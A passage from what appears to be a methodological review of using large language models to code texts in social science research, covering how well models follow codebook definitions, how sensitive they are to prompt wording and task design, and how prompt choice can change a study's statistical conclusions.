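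During development they checked whether the model's codes predicted the human ones, and they also examined semantic and content validity. In content analysis, the latter two usually mean that texts with the same code share a meaning and that the category covers the whole concept. They conclude that GPT-4o can be a valid coder, but only if researchers work on all three with the model.

Keeping 1,000 texts for the test is generous. Fang and colleagues, for instance, recommended 20–30% of the coded texts, which would be 300 to 450 here. If a model is right on 90% of texts, the 95% interval is about 2 percentage points either side with 1,000 test texts and 3.4 with 300. The larger test set is especially useful for rare categories, because if 5% of the texts are positive, it contains about 50 positives instead of 15. But it leaves only 500 texts, with about 25 positives, for finding the cases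 that need a rule.

If the same person coded the texts and wrote the prompt, rules that copy that person's habits still raise the score on a held-out set. The set also stops being held out once the researcher reads the model's errors on it and revises the prompt again.

Bunt and colleagues see it as an advantage that working with a model helps researchers refine their definitions, but human codes made before a change follow the old definition. If the researcher decides halfway through that quoted criticism doesn't count, for example, someone has to recode the held-out texts with the final rules, without seeing the model's codes. Ashkinaze and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing their codebook before anyone coded the validation answers.

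### Sending experts to the texts that divide the models

Reviewing errors is slow if an expert has to code hundreds of easy texts to find a few instructive ones. He and colleagues let models find the difficult texts first. They used a project in which two education researchers had spent six months developing a codebook for 29 things that tutors do, such as giving feedback. The researchers had saved the first version, from January 2026, and the final one, from July.

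Six models from different companies used the first version to code 6,595 new tutor utterances. For each utterance, He and colleagues calculated how much the models disagreed:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models, p is the share of models that chose a given code, and the sum covers every code that at least one model chose. D is 0 if all six models choose the same code and 1 if they choose six different ones. It is 0.39 if they split evenly between two codes and 0.61 if they split evenly between three.

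They then tried three ways of using this disagreement, each time with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writing the revised codebook:

- The experts edited revisions that the model had already drafted from the disputed utterances.
- The experts answered questions about how to draw the boundaries between codes.
- The experts coded disputed utterances and explained each decision, without seeing the models' codes.

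For the test, the six models used each codebook to code 4,032 other utterances that the experts had coded during the project. The researchers averaged the results over eight ways of combining the models' votes.

| Codebook | Time per expert for the revision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| First version, revised by the model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
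| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | up to 60.5% |
| Experts coded and explained 60 utterances each | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | six months of weekly work | 57.8% |

(The two figures in the third row depend on whether the codes that the experts hadn't reviewed kept their original text or the model's revision.)

Disagreement among the models showed where the codebook was unclear, but not what the experts wanted. When a model revised the codebook alone, it had to guess how to code borderline cases, and accuracy didn't improve. Editing its drafts didn't help either. Accuracy improved when the experts decided how to code the borderline cases. Two automatic prompt-improvement methods, which had no expert codes to learn from, did worse than the unrevised first version.

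He and colleagues conclude that their approach can shorten months of revision to days. The study doesn't quite show this, because the two experts had already spent six months on the project. Their explanations drew on everything they had learned, and an expert who knew only the January codebook might have explained the disputed utterances less well. The experts also used the three methods in the same order, with coding and explaining last, so practice may have helped that method most.

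The study shows that a few hours of explanation can capture knowledge that a long codebook hasn't conveyed to the models. The final codebook had an advantage in the test because the experts had developed it while coding the same 4,032 utterances, but it still scored seven points lower. Even with the best codebook, though, the models disagreed with the experts on more than a third of utterances, which is too many for most uses.

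A project with only one model can run it several times and look for codes that change, but this works only for some models. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times each on their 14 tasks. GPT-OSS 20B changed its code at least once on 41% of the texts that divided people and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B did so on 2% and 1%, so its repeated runs would have identified almost none of the texts that divided people.

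Model disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that all the models make, such as misreading the shorthand in the bargaining game that Baranski and colleagues recoded. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise researchers to first code a small random sample by hand and to use model disagreement only to choose further texts for review. They would stop revising the instructions when clearer wording no longer resolves the disagreements.

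## Whether the model follows the rules it is given

Putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the model uses it. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records crowd events in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while CAMEO, an older scheme for coding political events, does not. If a researcher gives a model the CAMEO definition and a report of a march against a police shooting, the model may correctly answer "protest", but it would probably give the same answer with the other definition or with none. To find out which meaning of "protest" the model applied, the researcher needs a text on which the definitions disagree, such as a report of a rally for a candidate.

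Definition adherence is how consistently a model applies the definition in the prompt instead of a meaning it already attaches to the label. The usual comparison with human codes measures it badly. If the codebook and everyday usage give different codes for 10% of texts, a model that ignores the codebook and applies everyday usage perfectly still matches careful human coders on 90%. Its errors all fall on the texts for which the researcher wrote the rules. If the everyday meaning is broader, every error is also a false positive, so the category looks more common than it is.

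If the prompt includes coded examples, a model can also get the right answer by copying the code of whichever example most resembles the new text.

### Tests that need no human codes

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, proposed seven tests of whether a model uses a codebook. A researcher can run four of them before anyone has coded a text:

- Legal labels: the model should return only labels that the codebook contains.
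- Definition recall: given a definition copied word for word from the codebook, the model should return its label.
- Example recall: given one of the codebook's own sample texts, the model should return the right label for it.
- Order: the codes should stay the same when the researcher reverses or shuffles the list of categories.

A model can pass the first three tests just by matching one piece of text with another, so passing them is weak evidence that it follows the rules, though failing them is a bad sign. The order test is harder to pass by accident because the order of the categories gives no information about the text.

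Halterman and Keith ran these tests with a codebook for 12 kinds of political violence in Pakistan. Three of the four models did well on the first three tests, and all four changed some codes when the order changed. These results are now out of date, since the models were small open ones from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Halterman and Keith expected newer models to overtake them quickly. The tests are still useful because they take only a few extra runs.

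Small models still had trouble with order in a more recent study. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters sort news reports into 15 kinds of action, such as threatening or giving aid. Reversing the order of a detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the codes on 312 texts. Accuracy only moved from 0.619 to 0.625, because about as many codes became right as became wrong, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the changes.

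The other three tests in *Codebook LLMs* require human codes. One adds an arbitrary rule that a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and inserts a remark about elephants into the text. The model is tested with and without the rule and the remark, and passes if it rejects the category when both are present and in none of the other three combinations. The two models given this test, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did poorly. The other two tests replace the label names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, or attach the names to the wrong definitions. Both models scored lower on both tests, so they had been relying partly on the names.

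An experiment in the published version of *Codebook LLMs* also supports this conclusion. Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.53 with the full codebook, 0.29 with only the label names, and 0.20 with only the names and definitions. The last two prompts also lacked the closing reminder to return only a label. Removing that reminder alone cut the score from 0.53 to 0.42, so badly formatted answers probably explain part of the drop.

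### Attaching each definition to another label

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, expanded the last of these tests into an audit. They kept the wording of every definition but moved each one to a different label.

In the Pakistan codebook, a riot is "a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups". Suppose the audit gives this definition to the label TERRORISM, and the definition of terrorism to some other label. The model then codes an invented report: "Members of two student unions fought with sticks outside a college, and eleven were hurt." If the model answers TERRORISM, it has followed the definition in the prompt, and if it answers RIOT, it has kept the original label, which human coders gave to such events. Any other label from the codebook, such as ASSASSINATION, counts as "other", and an answer without a usable label counts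 as invalid.

Mishra and colleagues made ten such rearrangements for each of three datasets and tested each on 1,000 texts. The table gives the average results for Mistral 7B. The last column, added here for comparison, shows how often a random choice among the labels would match the reassigned definition.

| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Other label | Invalid | Random choice |
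|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events in the US (8 categories) | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan (12) | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Sentences from party manifestos (49) | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

A model that followed every definition but made its usual mistakes would score well below 100% in the first column, because the audit starts from the human code. With the normal codebook, Mistral's F1 was about 0.64 on the protest reports, 0.55 on the Pakistan reports and 0.42 on the manifestos. Even allowing for such mistakes, it hardly followed the reassigned definitions, and on the protest reports it did so slightly less often than random choice would.

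The model didn't simply ignore the rearranged definitions either. On the Pakistan reports, it kept the original label only about a fifth of the time, and most of its answers matched neither the old arrangement nor the new one. The rearrangement had much less effect on the protest reports, where names like "rally" and "march" are nearly self-explanatory.

### What fine-tuning and examples teach

When a model does badly with a codebook, a common remedy is to fine-tune it on texts that people have coded. Halterman and Keith had raised Mistral 7B's F1 on the Pakistan reports from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. Mishra and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning also makes a model follow definitions better. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of the three datasets and repeated the audit with the same texts and rearrangements.

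Fine-tuning improved F1 under the normal codebook in all six cases. In the audit, it raised the share of answers that kept the original label, by 5 to 29 percentage points across the six cases. The share that followed the reassigned definition fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on the protest reports and rose by 2 points for Llama on the manifestos. The other three changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

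This is to be expected, because every training text came with the same codebook, so the model could learn which texts get which label without using the definitions. Halterman and Keith had seen a related problem, in which fine-tuned models performed poorly on codebooks that were not in the training data. They suggested that training on many codebooks might work better. Until someone shows that it does, a researcher who changes a definition after fine-tuning should assume that the model still applies the old one.

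Examples in the prompt can have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues found the human-coded texts most similar to each new text and put them in the prompt with their codes. On the Pakistan reports, 20 such examples raised Mistral's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. But giving each new text the most common code among the same 20 examples, without any language model, scored 0.76, so the examples' codes alone were enough to get nearly all the improvement.

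To test whether the model follows the definitions or the examples when they conflict, the researchers swapped the definitions of ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM, two codes that together cover about half of the Pakistan reports. In some prompts, they also swapped the two codes on the examples. The table gives F1 on the test texts, scored against whichever definitions the prompt contained.

| Definitions | Codes on the examples | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
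|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No examples | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Exchanged | No examples | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Original | Original | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Exchanged | Original | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Exchanged | Exchanged | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The larger model followed exchanged definitions fairly well when there were no examples. Adding examples with the old codes lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.39, and recoding the examples raised it to 0.79. So a researcher who revises a rule also has to recode the examples, because old examples can undo the revision. This effect varies by task. When Llama 70B had the original definitions but examples with two codes exchanged, it switched 79% of the affected codes on the Pakistan reports but only 9% on the manifestos.

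### Whether a swapped label is a fair test

A real codebook would not tell coders to label a student brawl "terrorism". A person who read that definition would probably assume it was a mistake, and might reasonably go by the category's name instead. The prompts may also have been inconsistent. Mishra and colleagues left the text of each entry unchanged, and in the version of the Pakistan codebook that Halterman and Keith print, the riot definition begins "A riot is" and one sample text is described as "an example of TERRORISM, not ASSASSINATION". If those sentences stayed in the prompts, they still supported the old names. He, Brandt and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own swapped prompts.

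Their results also suggest that the names cause much of the error. With the detailed codebook, their models' F1 was 0.08 when the names were swapped and 0.52 when neutral placeholders replaced them. Accuracy under the normal codebook was 0.62. The models could often apply a definition when no familiar word conflicted with it.

The objection is a good reason not to use the audit to predict ordinary coding errors. Mishra and colleagues call the rearrangements diagnostic and note that these rearrangements don't test whether a model can learn a new boundary for a category. But the objection doesn't explain the elephant test, where the rule is silly but clear and contradicts nothing else in the prompt, and the small models still failed to apply it consistently. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison before and after fine-tuning, since both versions of a model received the same odd request.

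A more serious limitation is that the audit covers only open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Greater size helped on some tasks but did not make the models follow new definitions reliably. On a sample of 200 Pakistan reports with one rearrangement, Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definition 24.5% of the time, against 6.0% for Mistral 7B, but Llama kept the original label 45.0% of the time. On the manifestos, Llama never followed the new definition.

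The strongest model in a published test of this kind seems to be GPT-4, from 2023. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave it pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. When the definitions were plainly wrong, such as one describing a "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true, GPT-4 declined to answer. That is arguably better than following the wrong definition or using the ordinary meaning without saying so, but an audit that records it as an invalid answer would not show this.

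Mohammadi and colleagues also tested slightly wrong definitions, which are closer to the errors that happen in research. One definition let the second sentence "follow" from the first if it was possibly true, not necessarily true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the slightly wrong and the correct definitions (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Applying the looser definition should have moved many pairs into the wrong category, so GPT-4 was probably using the meaning it had learned in training. On a hate speech task, slightly wrong definitions did lower its score, from 0.44 to 0.36.

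No comparable test of the frontier models of 2026 appears to have been published. These models may well do much better, since they are generally far better at following long instructions. There is also evidence that models somewhat newer than GPT-4 use information in the prompt. In the bargaining game that Baranski and colleagues recoded, the models found twice as many deals that excluded a player once the prompt explained the participants' shorthand. But that explanation supplied knowledge the models lacked and didn't require them to set aside a meaning they already had.

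### Constructs that differ from everyday usage

Researchers more often narrow or widen a familiar idea than reverse it. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested these changes with words such as "toxic" and "hateful" in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. Their plain-language summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of a player telling another "you are awful at this". The message may be toxic under an online-game rule that covers insults and disruption, but it isn't hate speech, which has to target a protected group.

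The researchers ran nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, among them social media posts, game chats and news comments. They gave the models each dataset's own definition, then substituted definitions from other datasets. The table shows averages over all models and datasets for four of the six substitutes. Confidence is the models' own rating of how sure they were.

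| Definition in the prompt | Change in the share of texts labelled positive | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | – | 82.0% | 88% |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | −12 points | 78.5% | 88% |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | −7 points | 82.6% | 91% |
| General toxicity | +9 points | 81.1% | 85% |
| Toxicity in games | +13 points | 76.4% | 89% |

The models labelled fewer texts when given a narrow definition and more when given a broad one, so they clearly used the definitions to some extent. This fits the audit's results if models can adjust the boundary of a familiar category more easily than they can apply an unrelated meaning to a familiar name. But nobody recoded the texts by hand under the substituted definitions, so although the number of labelled texts changed in the right direction, the study doesn't show whether the right texts changed label.

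Including the correct definition also helped only slightly. Accuracy averaged 80.3% when the prompt only named the category and 82.0% when it included the dataset's definition. Across all the prompts that added definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of the errors they had made with the name alone, and 20.8% of those made with over 90% confidence. Casanova and colleagues conclude that models keep their first interpretation of a concept. Some of the errors may be mistakes in the human codes, in which case the model was right not to change its answer. The Fox News definition did slightly better than the datasets' own definitions, which suggests that the original coders may not have followed their written rules closely either.

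Confidence ratings stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so they did not help detect a wrong definition. A high rating reflects at most certainty about the answer given the prompt. In a later paper, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith separate errors in applying a definition from errors caused by gaps in the definition, and argue that a more accurate model removes only the first kind. A model that applied the CAMEO definition perfectly would still give biased results in a study that ought to count supportive rallies.

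Casanova and colleagues suggest asking a model to explain the concept in its own words and comparing the answer with the codebook. They scored the similarity automatically and found that, within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the codebook's definition tended to code more accurately (r = 0.41, interval 0.15 to 0.62). Better models may simply write better definitions, so this is weak evidence about whether a model follows the codebook. The comparison is still an easy way to discover, for example, that a model interprets "negative" as bad news when the researcher means criticism.

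If a label's definition differs from its ordinary meaning, the researcher should probably rename the label. For example, a model asked whether "the writer criticises someone" doesn't have to set aside the ordinary sense of "negative". The researcher can run the prompts with the old and new names on the same texts without any human codes, and the texts whose codes change are good candidates for hand coding. This comparison misses texts that the model gets wrong under both names, so a person should also look for cases such as neutral flood reports and politely worded criticism.

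The held-out set then needs enough of these texts to give a separate result for them. This usually means oversampling them and reweighting the overall figures, as with a rare category.

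## Sensitivity to prompt wording

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's codes change when a researcher changes the prompt but not the coding rules. For example, she might rename a label, reword the definition, list the exclusions before the inclusions, or ask for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no". Inconsistency between identical runs is a different problem, in which the codes change even though the prompt, model and settings stay the same.

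A model can give the same answer every time it receives a prompt and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible answer, and with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 0 it returns the most probable one. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 52% for an article under one prompt, it returns "negative" every time, and if another wording lowers that probability to 48%, it returns "not negative" every time. Repeating either prompt would not reveal that the article is a close call.

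### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score 122 medical students' summaries of patient cases on six criteria. Each model scored every summary five times with each of four prompts, which differed in whether they included scored examples and whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores each time it received the same prompt, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of codes) of at least 0.99. But its agreement with the experts depended on the prompt, and was highest (71% of scores) when the prompt included scored examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

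The choice of statistic can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Mistral 7B's intraclass correlation across the five runs was at least 0.88 with every prompt, but its Fleiss' kappa was only 0.32 to 0.52. This may be because the intraclass correlation measures the reliability of the five runs' average, which would reach 0.88 even if a single run's reliability were only 0.60.

The prompts in that study differed in content as well as wording. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested wording alone by paraphrasing definitions without changing their rules. For comparison, the researchers swapped each definition for a competing published one and, for one model, reran some prompts unchanged. The models labelled each text as included, excluded or impossible to decide. The table shows the share of labels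 that changed for two of the six concepts.

| Concept and model | Same prompt again | Paraphrased definition | Competing definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest, Gemma 4 31B | – | 5.6% | 39.5% |
| Protest, Qwen 3.6 27B | – | 8.7% | 44.1% |
| Protest, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.0% | 12.0% | 47.1% |
| Assassination, Gemma 4 31B | – | 11.7% | 53.7% |
| Assassination, Qwen 3.6 27B | – | 15.2% | 40.3% |
| Assassination, Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.2% | 12.1% | 48.6% |

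(Gemma and Qwen ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and the researchers assumed that they would repeat themselves exactly.)

On the protest texts, paraphrasing changed more than twice as many of Claude's labels as running the same prompt again. On the assassination texts, the two figures were equal, so the paraphrases may have had no effect beyond randomness. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs covered only 182 labels. Still, a researcher who tests paraphrases without repeating the original prompt can't distinguish the effect of wording from randomness.

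For every concept and model, changing the rules altered 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as changing the wording. This is better evidence than the older tests provided that recent models use the definition in the prompt. For example, the Crowd Counting Consortium excluded labour strikes from its protest definition in 2024. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the 2024 edition instead of the 2021 one, it moved 309 texts from included to excluded and 14 the other way.

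Paraphrasing changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of labels across the six concepts, but both the lowest and highest figures are misleading. The lowest is for hate speech, which no model applied to more than 3.3% of the texts under any definition. Changing 1.4% of all labels could therefore affect a large part of this rare category.

The highest figure, 22.2%, is for fake news, which Claude labelled in batches of up to 50 claims, usually giving a whole batch the same label. With the original wording, it labelled four of the twelve batches as impossible to decide and the rest as excluded. With both paraphrases, it labelled everything as excluded, so those four batches account for the entire difference. When the researchers sent one of them again with the original prompt, all 50 labels changed, so the apparent effect of wording may be random variation in those four batches.

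Other paraphrase tests also give very different results. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label whether work tasks are exposed to automation, and three paraphrases of the prompt reproduced 84% to 89% of the original labels on 1,000 tasks. GPT-5.4 wrote all three paraphrases, and their results were closer to one another than to the original's. Paraphrases by a single model may show less variation than prompts by different researchers would. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) compared prompts with the same meaning on a standard classification benchmark and found that agreement between pairs of prompts varied by more than 40 percentage points.

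### Sensitivity to the way the task is set up

Codes can change even when the instructions stay the same. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed but varied whether the model judged the two categories together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

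The median kappa between identical runs was 0.91. It was 0.76 between two designs with the same model, even though the researchers had first taken the majority label of the three runs to reduce randomness. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and design.

Showing six tweets at a time raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking about both categories together raised the share that models labeled offensive by 2.7 points on average, but in an earlier experiment with the same tweets it lowered the share that human coders labeled offensive by 6.0 points. A pilot with human coders therefore can't show how a design will affect a model's labels.

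Human annotators are also sensitive to task design. Across five versions of the human task, the share of tweets marked as hate speech had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points across the six model designs that, like the human ones, did not ask for confidence. For offensive language, the figures were 3.3 and 4.6. The human and model designs differed, so the comparison is only approximate.

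Asking a model how confident it is does not solve the problem of prompt sensitivity. Requesting confidence raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 points, and showing six tweets at a time lowered the average stated confidence by 6.6 points. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence mostly reflects whether the model will give the same label again. Their calibration figures don't quite support this, because stated confidence was slightly closer to the rate of agreement with another prompt design than with another run of the same prompt. It was much further from the rate of agreement with people, so a researcher who keeps only confident labels may still keep many that people would reject.

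### Personas and step-by-step reasoning

Prompting guides often recommend giving the model a persona, such as "You are an expert political scientist", or asking it to reason step by step. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested both on four political science tasks: approval of proposals in meetings of European ministers, the tone of economic news, the topics of parliamentary speeches, and how near or distant speakers make the effects of climate change seem. They used six open models with 20 to 72 billion parameters and fixed the definitions and examples before running any experiments.

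Averaged over the models, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a persona made much difference, but the results varied widely by model and task. On the climate task, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.64, while a persona lowered it to 0.23. On economic news, step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47. GPT OSS improved modestly on average with either technique but got worse with step-by-step reasoning on the approval task.

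McLaren and colleagues report that the average effects of individual choices (main effects) mattered less than how those effects varied with other choices (interactions). The effect of adding examples to the prompt also depended on the model. Examples raised DeepSeek R1's F1 on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68 but lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two best models without examples, by 0.04 and 0.03. A different model did best on each task.

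The size of the swings is less certain than the general pattern. The climate task uses nested questions, and the last one has human codes for only about 45 of the 1,037 sentences. The models also ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so some of the smaller differences may be random. But Reiter and colleagues, using far more data, found the same kind of reversals between models.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested both techniques, using 64 prompts on 14 tasks. Giving the model a role raised agreement with people by about 1.3 percentage points on average, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it by 0.6, compared with 3.1 for including classification rules. These studies suggest that a persona is worth trying only if the researcher can check the results against human codes, because it is likely to raise agreement only slightly and could lower it a lot.

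### When the choice of prompt decides the finding

Most researchers code texts to test a hypothesis, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how often the choice of model and prompt changes the result of such a test. They collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts.

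For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human codes and one with each set of model labels, and counted four kinds of error:

- a false effect, where only the model's labels give a significant difference
- a missed effect, where only the human codes do
- a reversed effect, where both are significant but in opposite directions
- a wrong size, where both agree on significance and direction but not on how large the difference is

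The table gives the average rates for some of the models. The overall risk is the average of the error rate for hypotheses without a real effect and the error rate for hypotheses with a real effect.

| Source of labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% | 42% |
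| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% | 77% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% | – |

The last column includes effects that were too small as well as too large, although Baumann and colleagues describe them as exaggerated in their abstract. Even for GPT-4o, only 2.7% of the correctly detected effects were within 10% of the size estimated from the human codes. High accuracy helped, but on one task, some configurations with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses.

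The term "LLM hacking" covers both accidents like these and deliberate manipulation. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. For the hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. With only the seven best models, some combination still produced a false effect in 70% of cases and hid a real one in 68%. These figures come from varying the model as well as the prompt, so they don't show how much rewording alone could change the results.

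Baumann and colleagues revised their abstract in October 2025, a month after the first version. They had originally called the standard statistical corrections for model errors largely ineffective. They now acknowledge that the corrections can restore valid inference, but warn that they reduce false positives while missing more real effects. They also moved the finding about deliberate misuse to the front and now claim that "virtually anything", rather than anything, can be made to look significant.

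The 31% is measured against significance tests on the human codes, which have errors of their own. If the human codes give p = 0.04 and the model's give p = 0.06, the study counts a missed effect, although the two results are nearly the same. Error rates were highest close to the 0.05 threshold, where the rate of false effects approached 70%. Results can also depend on which humans do the coding. In the economic experiments that Baranski and colleagues recoded, replacing one human team's codes with another's changed the significance of three of 12 tests. Baumann and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 31% is specific to LLMs. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

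In a regression predicting which configurations would lead to wrong conclusions, prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, which seems to contradict the other results. But the regression included only two features of a prompt, whether it contained examples and whether it was detailed, so it shows that neither feature reliably made wrong conclusions more or less likely. Individual prompts can still change a conclusion, but researchers can't predict which ones will from general advice on writing prompts.

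### What ordinary confidence intervals leave out

An ordinary confidence interval covers the choice of texts but not the choice of prompt. Suppose that 30% of articles are negative, and that equally good prompts give shares that vary around 30% with a standard deviation of σ. If a researcher codes N texts with V prompts and averages the results, the variance of the estimated share is roughly

p(1 − p) / N + σ² / V

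where p is the share. The first part shrinks as she adds texts, but the second shrinks only as she adds prompts. The table shows the resulting intervals for σ = 3 percentage points.

| Texts | Prompts | Ordinary interval | Interval that includes prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±2.8 points | ±6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | ±0.9 | ±5.9 |
| 1,000 | 5 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 |
| 10,000 | 5 | ±0.9 | ±2.8 |

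With one prompt, coding ten times as many texts barely improves the estimate but makes the ordinary confidence interval about a third as wide. That interval would contain the true value of 30% about 61% of the time with 1,000 texts, but only 23% of the time with 10,000. Coding 1,000 texts with five prompts gives a more precise estimate than coding 10,000 with one, and takes half as many requests.

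*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals based on one LLM judge and one prompt can be too narrow. Three LLM judges, using five prompt wordings each, scored answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the target and calculated ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the target about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they did so only 78% of the time. In two other applications, on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones.

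Much of the missing variance came from the choice of judge. When several models rated whether chatbot answers were safe, differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the overall result, while the average effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Another 12% arose because the same wording affected different judges differently, the kind of interaction McLaren and colleagues describe.

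The size of the prompt variance also depends on which prompts count as equivalent. On a multiple-choice test, four wordings gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the model's answers were cut off. Messing excluded this prompt because it changed the answer format. Including it would have raised the share of the variance related to prompts from under 3% to 70%.

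Reiter and colleagues made a similar calculation for their 3,000 tweets. The ordinary interval for the share of offensive tweets was ±1.5 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs, designs and models widened it to ±12.8 points, and the equivalent interval for hate speech was ±17.7. These intervals apply to a researcher who picks a model and a design at random. A researcher who has tested the configuration against human codes can rule out the worst combinations and should face less uncertainty.

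### Texts that divide people

Prompt sensitivity varies between texts in a corpus. Nakamura and colleagues ran their 64 prompts on seven open models and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen prompts would give the same text different codes. They then compared the texts that all three human coders had coded the same way with the rest. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | More reliable tasks: people agreed | People disagreed | Less reliable tasks: people agreed | People disagreed |
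|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 16.5% | 5.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 18.1% | 10.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6% | 17.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% |

For six of the seven models, the prompt mattered significantly more on texts that people disagreed on. The exception was Mistral 7B, the weakest model in the study, whose codes changed often on all texts. These prompts varied more than paraphrases do, because they included or left out whole parts, such as the classification rules. But the result fits the earlier example of the article with a probability of 52%. Small changes to the prompt mostly affect close calls, many of which are also hard for people to decide.

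Some of a capable model's prompt sensitivity therefore reflects unclear texts or rules, and better wording can't remove all of it. Researchers can run a few paraphrases of the prompt on a sample and list the texts whose codes change, which quickly identifies candidates for human review or for a new rule on borderline cases.

Because of this pattern, tests on cleaned data can also understate the effect of prompt wording. Where Baumann and colleagues had several human codes per text, they dropped the texts on which the annotators disagreed to get a trustworthy reference. Those are probably the texts whose labels would have changed most often under a different prompt.

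### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to finalise the prompt before coding the corpus. This takes little effort and prevents the researcher from choosing, perhaps unknowingly, the wording that gives the expected result. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and settings publicly in advance and reporting the results of every registered configuration. However, the researcher may later find a flaw in the prompt that can't be corrected without departing from the plan. The result may also be atypical, since another wording could have given a quite different one.

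McLaren and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't want to revise the prompt should give the model the codebook the human coders used. One human-coded sample is then enough, because the prompt isn't tuned to fit it. But the researchers miss the improvement they could get by using the model's errors to find missing rules and adding them to the prompt.

Anyone who revises the prompt needs a held-out set, and creating one mainly takes human coders' time. McLaren and colleagues, like Fang and colleagues, recommend a three-way split of the coded texts. The final test measures how well the chosen prompt works on new texts, but not how well another prompt would have worked. Two prompts that each match 90% of the human codes can disagree with each other on up to 20% of the texts. If one of these prompts errs only by wrongly marking articles as negative and the other errs only by failing to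 mark negative ones, their estimates of the share of negative articles will be 20 percentage points apart.

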